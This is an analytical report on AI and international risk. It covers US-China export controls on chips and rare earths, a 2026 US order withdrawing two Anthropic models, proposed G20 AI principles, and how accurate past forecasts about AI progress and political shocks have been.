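The Atlantic Council's percentages are the shares of respondents who expected an event, not the probability that it will happen. If every respondent put the chance of an attack on Taiwan at 55%, all of them might say they expected one, and the survey would report 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are probabilities. Spread evenly over the period, they imply a chance of about 1.2% over five years for the median expert and 0.2% for the median superforecaster. These forecasts cover only an enormous nuclear catastrophe, so the chance of an attack with a single nuclear weapon that kills fewer people is higher.

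American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. They emphasised the difficulty of an amphibious invasion and the possibility of American intervention. Better Chinese military AI could change that judgement, but so could many other things, such as new ships or a different government in Taipei.

By a rough estimate, AI might raise the chance of war between the United States and China over five years from 7% to about 8%. The 7% is based on how rarely the two countries have fought. The chance that leaders in either country come to believe a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may be about 20% over that period, because AI is improving quickly and both governments already treat it as a contest. If they did believe it, the chance that they would respond with an open military attack might be 5%, because the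 other side could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Multiplying 20% by 5% gives the added percentage point, which is roughly an eighth of the total risk.

Both inputs are guesses, and the result leaves out the dangers of bad advice, false media and threats to nuclear forces, for which there is even less data. Raising the 5% to 25% would add five percentage points instead of one. To justify the higher figure, a forecaster would need to explain why leaders who have avoided war between nuclear powers over Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan would accept it over a computer program whose abilities they can't reliably measure.

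## Has competition over AI already disrupted relations between states?

A government may refuse to sell chips to a rival even if it would never bomb the rival's data centres. The United States and China have both used restrictions of this kind since 2022, and some of them stopped factories or shut off services within weeks. The two governments have continued to deal with each other, and their trade truce of November 2025 was still in force in early December 2026.

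### How a refusal to sell works

When most of the world buys something from a few suppliers, a government with power over those suppliers can cut off its rivals. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this method "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. AI depends on several such suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of those chips. American companies design most AI chips and run the best models. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

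The US government can also restrict sales by foreign companies, because its export controls cover many goods made abroad with American technology. China announced a similar rule for rare earths in October 2025.

The less stock a buyer has, the sooner a refusal hurts it. Suppose a carmaker uses 1,000 magnets a week and has 6,000 in its warehouse. If its supplier suddenly needs an export licence that takes nine weeks, the factory closes for three weeks, even if the government eventually approves the sale.

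Chips last for years, so a refusal to sell them takes effect more slowly. If an AI company with 10,000 chips planned to double its supply every year, a refusal would leave it with 10,000 after two years instead of 40,000. It could keep running its existing models but would fall behind in training new ones. A company that rents chips or uses a model on somebody else's computers has no stock, so the supplier can cut it off within hours. A model the company has already downloaded is the safest supply, because nobody can take it back.

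### The measures and the replies

The table lists the main interruptions. It leaves out tariffs, which did more to start the 2025 dispute than AI did.

| Measure | Who lost supply | How long |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, October 2022 | Chinese AI developers and chip makers | Still in force, with many changes |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, December 2024 | American manufacturers | 11 months, then paused |
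| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Magnet buyers worldwide, especially carmakers | Severe shortage for two to three months; licences still required |
| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Chinese AI developers | About three months |
| Chinese ban on exports from Nexperia's plants in China, October 2025 | Carmakers worldwide | About a month, then eased |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Few buyers, because China paused most of the controls before they took effect | Pause runs to 10 January 2027 |
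| US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Every customer for those models | 19 days |
| Chinese draft controls on 23 AI technologies, October 2026 | Nobody yet | Still a draft |
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Chinese companies that rent chips abroad | Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence |

The 2022 controls slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. Nvidia designed slower chips that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek used one of these to train the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. The US government had banned that chip in October 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls, interrupted by retreats.

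The clearest response to an AI measure came in December 2024, when China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after the US government restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, while antimony goes into products such as ammunition and flame retardants. Some supplies still got around the ban. Reuters found that the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico over the next few months as in the previous three years combined.

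China's April 2025 licensing rules did far more damage, but they were a reply to President Trump's tariffs. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. Exports returned to normal by August, after the two governments negotiated a partial truce. In July the US government also let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the supply of magnets. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

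The dispute escalated again in late September 2025, when the US government extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes basic chips for cars, and China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The shortage made Honda halt production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, and China began allowing exports again in November. Also in October, China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign products that contained them, with special scrutiny for advanced chips and military AI. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each side paused its latest measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its pause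 by two months while the two sides negotiated a lasting deal. The pause never covered the April 2025 licences, as Global Rift points out, so China can still slow deliveries without announcing anything.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

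The order hurt Americans and their allies more than it hurt China, because Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The government's concern was cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), so the order is also a poor example of pressure on another state. But foreign governments and companies learned that they could lose a leading American model overnight for reasons unrelated to them. A bank in Frankfurt that had rebuilt its fraud checks around Fable 5, for example, would have had no stockpile to draw on. It would have had to switch to an older model, another American supplier subject to the same government, or a downloadable model, the best of which are Chinese.

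### Two new controls in autumn 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft list of 23 technologies includes some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites or apps. Technology that Chinese companies have already made public is exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The registration requirement adds paperwork but has not yet cut off anyone's access to the technology.

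The American rule of 19 November is more serious, because it applies to rented chips. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still use them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the existing controls this way. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

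The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Large AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers almost any serious training project.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the US government refuses most applications, Chinese companies could lose a lot of computing power at once. Losing all such access would be a severe but gradual setback for Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if that happens, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown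 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government suspects that some chips sent there end up in China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt.

### What would the loss of Taiwan's chips cost?

A blockade of Taiwan would interrupt far more than any of these measures, because most of TSMC's advanced production is still there. That production would be hard to replace, since ASML's machines are useless to a company that doesn't know how to run them, and rivals have struggled to match TSMC's decades of experience. TSMC has made some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona since 2025.

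| Estimate | Event | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year | The United States joins the war, Taiwan's chip exports stop, and trade between China and the West collapses |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade lasting a year | 5% of world output | Taiwan loses its trade with the rest of the world, but there is no full-scale war |
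| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk | No sanctions, military escalation or knock-on effects |
| Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, 2023 | Invasion that stops TSMC's production | $600 billion to over $1 trillion a year for several years | Counts only the effect of losing TSMC's chips |

The estimates measure different things, so their range doesn't show how much researchers disagree about one event. Rhodium's figure includes sales that companies might lose, which is not the same as a fall in output. Comparing Haines's estimate with Bloomberg's suggests that chips might account for only a small part of the cost of a war, and the collapse of other trade for much of the rest. But Bloomberg's researchers gave chips more weight, because a car or phone that lacks one cheap chip can't be sold.

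A blockade would probably do more financial damage than these estimates imply, because all of them predate most of the current spending on data centres. AI companies now account for much of the US stock market's value, and their plans depend on a steady supply of new chips. Existing data centres would keep running during a blockade, but investors would have to revalue companies that could no longer expand.

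Some writers call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield", because China would harm its own economy by attacking. American export controls have weakened this protection, since Chinese companies can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips and would lose less in a war. But Bloomberg estimated that a war would still reduce China's output by 16.7% in the first year, compared with 6.7% for the United States.

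### Does dependence restrain both sides or tempt them to act first?

One forecast is that neither government will go too far, because each needs what the other sells. The opposite forecast is that each will cut off the other's supply while it still can. An example with two invented countries shows how both can be right at different times.

In a hypothetical example, Hazel makes chips and Yew refines minerals. Each country loses 10 units a year if it is cut off and gains 4 by cutting off the other, because that slows a rival. If Hazel stops selling chips, Yew stops selling minerals, and each loses a net 6 units a year, so neither has a reason to start. Acting first gives no advantage either, because an embargo, unlike a successful missile strike, leaves the other side fully able to retaliate.

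Now suppose Hazel builds refineries that will reduce its loss from 10 units to 3. Once they open, Hazel would gain 1 unit from a complete break in trade, and Yew would still lose 6. Yew can foresee this, so it has a reason to use its power over minerals before the refineries are ready, either to demand a lasting deal or to stop Hazel from building them.

Most of the evidence since 2025 supports the first forecast. The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. On 24 November, news came that China had extended its separate pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension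 to US until January 2027* (Open Magazine, 2026). In December 2024, by contrast, China had responded to a chip measure within a day by banning those minerals. Eurasia Group had forecast a US-China breakdown for 2025. Its own review, *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* (GZERO Media), says China's power over minerals made both sides more careful.

But there are signs of the second pattern too. China's October 2025 controls covered equipment and technology for processing rare earths, which other countries need to build their own refineries. The US government has bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and China is pushing its companies to use Chinese chips. These efforts make each country less vulnerable if the other refuses to supply it, but they remove its reason for restraint. The riskiest time will be when one side has almost stopped depending on the other, but the other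 still depends on it. New mines and refineries take years to build, so this is more likely to happen towards 2030 than in 2027.

Between October 2022 and December 2026, at least two Chinese refusals to export were severe enough to close factories abroad: the export licence requirements of April 2025 and the ban on Nexperia's exports that October. Both came in 2025, so about one year in four had a severe refusal, and Laplace's rule then gives a chance of roughly a third a year. If AI were the main reason in a quarter of such years, the chance of a severe refusal over AI in the next five years would be about 35%. The quarter is a guess, set below a half because neither severe case was mainly about AI, but well above zero because several milder measures were.

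### Agreements and the "Manchester Compact"

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but held no second round of talks before President Biden left office. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

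Accounts of the Shenzhen summit differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to set basic safety rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that their meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day produced no new agreement on advanced technology. Both could be accurate if the guardrails are still an intention.

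The trade truce has a better record than the talks about AI safety. It has lasted more than a year, probably because each side can check whether the other is complying. An American manufacturer knows within weeks whether the minerals it ordered have arrived, but nobody outside a Chinese or American AI company can easily tell whether the company has followed a safety rule. But the truce is easy to end, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to test it.

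Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office statement *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
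- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first aim is partly a research problem. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore sign the compact in good faith and still be unable to show that its companies' most advanced models met this aim.

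G20 members may also disagree about how much new regulation they want. In September their ministers unanimously adopted the "Carolina principles" for new technologies, which recommend using existing rules where possible and writing new ones only for new problems, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Burnham could argue that AI able to improve itself is a new problem.

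None of the four aims would stop a government from withholding chips, minerals or models. If a government promised to give notice before cutting off a service that foreign hospitals or banks rely on, that promise would be easier to verify than one about AI safety. With 90 days' notice, as in the remote-access rule, the Frankfurt bank could have moved its fraud checks to another model.

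## How accurate are short-range forecasts about AI and political shocks?

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their predictions about the disruption it would cause are harder to judge, because few people who predicted a shock gave both a probability and resolution criteria. Predictions of disruption that were clear enough to score overstated it more often than they understated it.

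### The tournament of 2022

The best-measured record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, made predictions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

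| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

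If we treat these figures as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

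Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

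The group median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as forecasters did about AI.

Hardly any of the resolved questions concerned institutional shocks. They covered bioweapons, energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress, but not bank runs or disputed elections. The closest was whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives median forecasts of 1.5% for superforecasters, 2% for the four nuclear experts who answered, and 3.3% for general experts on existential risk. No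 such attack occurred, so their Brier scores are 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.001. These scores are all nearly perfect and provide almost no evidence about which group understood the danger best.

The tournament also does little to show whose views on larger risks to believe, because participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about catastrophes by 2100.

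### Eurasia Group's yearly lists

Every January, Eurasia Group publishes ten "top risks" for the year, and its media company, GZERO Media, reviews the list at year's end. These reviews are closer to self-assessment than to independent marking. For example, *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* includes a note that Willis Sparks has contributed to the lists for 20 years.

| Risk and rank | What Eurasia Group predicted | GZERO's verdict |
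|---|---|---|
| "Ungoverned AI", 4th in 2024 | Regulation would fail to keep up, and powerful models would spread beyond governments' control | AI distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, but much greater disruption was still to come |
| "AI Unbound", 8th in 2025 | Governments would regulate lightly, and harm from AI would multiply | Hard to evaluate, and perhaps "a bit early" |
| "US-China Breakdown", 3rd in 2025 | An "unmanaged decoupling" that risked a broader crisis | The least accurate prediction of the year |

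The "Ungoverned AI" forecast was about regulation, but the verdict on it is about distorted politics. In Romania, paid promotion and coordinated accounts did more to distort politics than generative AI did.

"AI Unbound" was worded so vaguely that it was easy to grade generously. Eurasia Group (2025) predicted that "the risks and collateral damage from unbound AI will multiply". "Multiply" could mean a 10% rise or a doubling, and "collateral damage" could be anything from email scams to a stock market crash. In its review, GZERO Media mentioned that China had pressed the Trump administration into allowing chip exports and that the Communist Party could manage AI's effects on Chinese politics. Neither point shows whether AI did more harm in 2025 than in 2024.

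Calling a forecast for a single year "a bit early" is also lenient. If the harm multiplies in 2027, the forecast for 2025 was still wrong, and a company that acted on it will have paid for two years of unnecessary precautions.

A version that could be scored might read:

- **Question:** During 2025, will a bank, a stock exchange or a national election authority suspend normal service for at least one full day because of an AI system's error or misuse?
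- **Who decides:** The answer is yes if a public authority concludes by 30 June 2026 that AI was the main cause.
- **Probability:** 5%

This version is much narrower than the original question, and scams or job losses would need separate questions. But it leaves a reviewer little room to interpret the result afterwards. No publicly known event in 2025 meets the rule, so a forecast of 5% would score 0.0025 and a forecast of 60% would score 0.36.

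GZERO judged the "US-China Breakdown" prediction more strictly. A lenient reviewer could have called it a partial success, because Chinese export restrictions closed car factories in several countries that year. But it was easier to mark as wrong because it described a relationship breaking down, and by December the two governments had clearly agreed to a truce.

For at least six of the 20 risks on the two lists, the reviewers said the damage was smaller than Eurasia Group had feared or than it could have been. In 2024, for instance, high interest rates did not cause the debt defaults in developing countries that some had expected. But not every warning was exaggerated. Eurasia Group predicted that alarming moves by Iran would provoke swift American and Israeli strikes in 2025, and both countries attacked Iran in June.

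GZERO has not yet reviewed the 2026 list. Eurasia Group (2026) warned about AI companies' business models and also said AI could not meet investors' expectations "in the short term". A reviewer could judge the latter claim right based on the November sell-off or wrong based on October's record share prices.

The State of AI Report, which investors run, marks its own predictions more systematically. By its count, 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. It puts its success rate at 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half. The predictions carry no probabilities, so this rate is hard to judge. It would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-five chance of coming true, but poor if each was nearly certain.

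### "AI 2027" after 20 months

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, describes a race between the United States and China in which AI learns to automate AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published it in April 2025. Most of the political crises in the scenario happen in 2027, but some of its predictions were for earlier dates.

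| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company reaches yearly revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The US Department of Defense expands its contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026 | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, and OpenAI later expanded its own |
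| US shares rise by 30% in 2026 | The S&P 500 was up about 7% on 4 December |

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure gives each category equal weight because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The review rates most of the predictions without numbers as on schedule.

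The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had helped with the scenario's original timelines, revisited the scenario a year after publication. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one forecaster was struck by several parallels between the scenario's politics and real events. In the scenario, for example, people who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions at the leading company in May 2027. In reality, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as the government does in the scenario.

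The first parallel is loose, because removing individual employees from a company that works closely with the government is very different from the government blacklisting the company. Anyone who compares a long story with a year of news will find some matches, and the FutureSearch forecaster acknowledged that the accuracy of a story is hard to measure. FutureSearch also noted that little had been heard from China, which has a major role in the scenario.

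The success rate in one independent count depends heavily on which categories are included. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April 2026. Of those 27, only 14 were confirmed (26% of all predictions). Another four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine could not be tested yet. Excluding the last two groups raises the success rate to 87% (27 of 31).

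The scenario's claims about AI companies have held up better than its claims about the wider world. Discussing a critical review by Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers said that AI companies' revenue was even further ahead of the scenario than before and that valuations had roughly caught up. A harder test comes at the end of 2026, when the leading company would have $55 billion in yearly revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation under the scenario. Second Thoughts reports that one of the scenario's writers has acknowledged AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

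### What the expert panel has got wrong so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids many of these problems by asking for probabilities and publishing the rules in advance. It has run since 2025, so only a few of its forecasts can be checked.

One early result again shows experts underestimating AI. In a late-2025 survey, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together already solved three.

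The panel's forecasts about jobs and the economy mostly have later deadlines. The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, close to the 2025 level but down from 15% in 2023. This forecast implies continued weakness rather than a sudden collapse, so it isn't evidence that the experts overrate disruption.

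The panel can also show whether forecasters change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panel repeated a question for the first time. The question, from its first survey, was how AI will affect society by 2040.

### Experts, a forecasting community and AI on American politics

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, runs the closest thing to a scored test of forecasts about political shocks. Few of its questions are about AI, but they show how well people predict political trouble in general. On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can estimate the chance of events such as mass pardons for the president's allies or a journalist facing espionage charges.

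Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events it tracked for 2025 and 2026 had occurred by August 2026. Four had happened before the questions opened in December 2025. The other seven included the five events that the Metaculus community had considered most likely, which is a good result, and two that it had given only a 13% and a 7% chance.

In July, Bright Line Watch also asked 568 political scientists and three AI systems about some of the same events. Political scientists have usually been too pessimistic, so the researchers adjusted their answers to account for that. One question was whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026.

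| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists, adjusted | 14% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Metaculus community | 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Median of three AI systems | 37% | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Under the rules, the answer cannot become no until the period ends on 31 December, unless the event becomes impossible earlier.

A refusal to concede is only an attempt to overturn a result. If one happened, the political scientists gave a 27% chance that the losing candidate or nobody would be in office by the end of January 2027. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of a refusal gives about a 4% chance of the more serious outcome. Many warnings about elections do not separate these steps, which makes the more serious outcome sound as likely as a refusal. Bright Line Watch thinks the 27% is probably too high.

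The AI systems were good at finding facts that people had missed. For example, one question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign soon after leaving active duty. A former vice-admiral had already registered to run for Congress, so two of the systems put the probability at 99% or more, while the Metaculus community put it at 7%. Metaculus resolved the question as yes.

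But the AI systems also counted some events that did not qualify. One gave a 98% chance that a state would lose a law protecting people from lawsuits meant to silence them, because it thought this had already happened. Bright Line Watch disagreed, and the community stayed at 3%. On questions about 2027 and 2028, for which no past event could count, the AI systems and the community agreed much more closely (a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.30). This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how to read the rules. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also shows that the forecasts date from different days between June and August, so the comparison is not fair.

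### Has AI caught up with the best human forecasters?

AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best people on short-range questions, though experts dispute how close they are. In July 2026, several were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters for the first time on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

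The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments that become less reliable every year. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters in the test had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas in practice they work in teams and revise often. It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the market prices the model was given (a correlation of 0.994). Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable.

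The second one has independent support. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it.

From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same 99 questions. The AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, too little to rule out luck, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the true outcome to the AI team's. If the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% probability, a 20-point gap would mean that the AI team gave it 49%, and a 1.25-point gap would mean 59%.

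Shocks may be harder for AI to predict than the events in these questions. Most questions asked about events a few months away, such as petrol prices or car deliveries, for which plenty of past data exists. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI and the best human forecasters are now too close in accuracy to rank, but he doubts that either is especially reliable about long-term or very strange events. He also cites Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, because chance limits how predictable such events are. The results so far are consistent with that prediction.

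An AI forecaster that relies on market prices would be least useful in a panic, because it would repeat traders' mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Fed did raise rates again.

### Do forecasters underrate AI and overrate disruption?

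The first half of this pattern holds for most general forecasters. It appears in the 2022 tournament, the expert panel and even forecasts of how well AI will forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. AI had roughly matched that score by July, although many of the superforecasters had warned that this would prove little.

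People who already expected very fast AI progress have overestimated some benchmark scores. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, expected 88% by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. But the AI Futures Project reports that the same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

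The evidence that forecasters overrate disruption is weaker. The best example is the warning about the 2024 elections, followed by Eurasia Group's US-China forecast. Gensler's prediction of a financial crisis and the Citrini scenario have years left to run, so they aren't evidence either way yet. Most of these warnings came from people whose job is to identify dangers and who gave no probabilities. A regulator who names ten dangers and sees one happen may have judged the risks quite well.

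People also tend to check predictions that somebody made, which leaves out shocks nobody predicted. A fair test would start with a list of events and check what forecasters had said about each one beforehand. That list would include the US order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Forecasters can underrate political events too, as the Metaculus community did with its forecasts of 7% and 13%.

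This pattern may arise because a company can improve a model's test score by itself, while a shock usually requires several more things to happen. For AI agents to cause a bank run, for example, customers have to give them control of deposits, the agents have to react alike, and the bank and its regulator have to respond too slowly. If these steps are independent and each has a 40% chance of happening within the period, the chance of all three is about 6%. A forecaster who considers only the agents' capabilities will therefore expect the shock too soon.

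By the same reasoning, it is risky to assume that the shocks will never come. If AI reaches each level of ability earlier than expected, the remaining steps may start earlier too. Raising the chance of each of the three steps from 40% to 70% would raise the chance of all three from 6% to 34%. False alarms from years when few people used AI agents are therefore weak evidence about years when most people do.

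### Why "never" scores well and prepares people badly

Predicting that nothing will happen is an easy way to be right. Forecasters writing in UnHerd listed among their 2025 successes a prediction that India and Pakistan would not have a "significant war". The two countries fought for four days that May, so whether the prediction was right depends on what "significant" means. Even a clear success would show little skill, because most feared wars do not happen in any given year.

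A good score can still be a poor guide, as an invented example shows. Officials want to know which of 100 countries will have a banking crisis next year. Fifteen have had a lending boom, and three of those will have a crisis, as will one of the other 85. A crisis costs $60 billion, or $30 billion if the government has prepared. Preparing costs $1 billion per country, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis is above about 3.3% (1 ÷ 30). Each government follows the forecaster's advice.

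| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score | Cost of crises and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% for every country | 0.040 | $240 billion |
| Base rate | 4% for every country | 0.038 | $220 billion |
| Alarmist | 15% for every country | 0.051 | $220 billion |
| Selective | 20% for the 15 countries with booms, 1% for the rest | 0.034 | $165 billion |

The forecaster who says "never" is right about 96 of the 100 countries and has a better Brier score than the alarmist, but following the alarmist's advice costs $20 billion less because every country prepares. The selective forecaster does best on both measures. Following the selective forecaster's advice saves $75 billion compared with "never", but the lead in Brier score is only 0.006, which would be hard to distinguish from luck.

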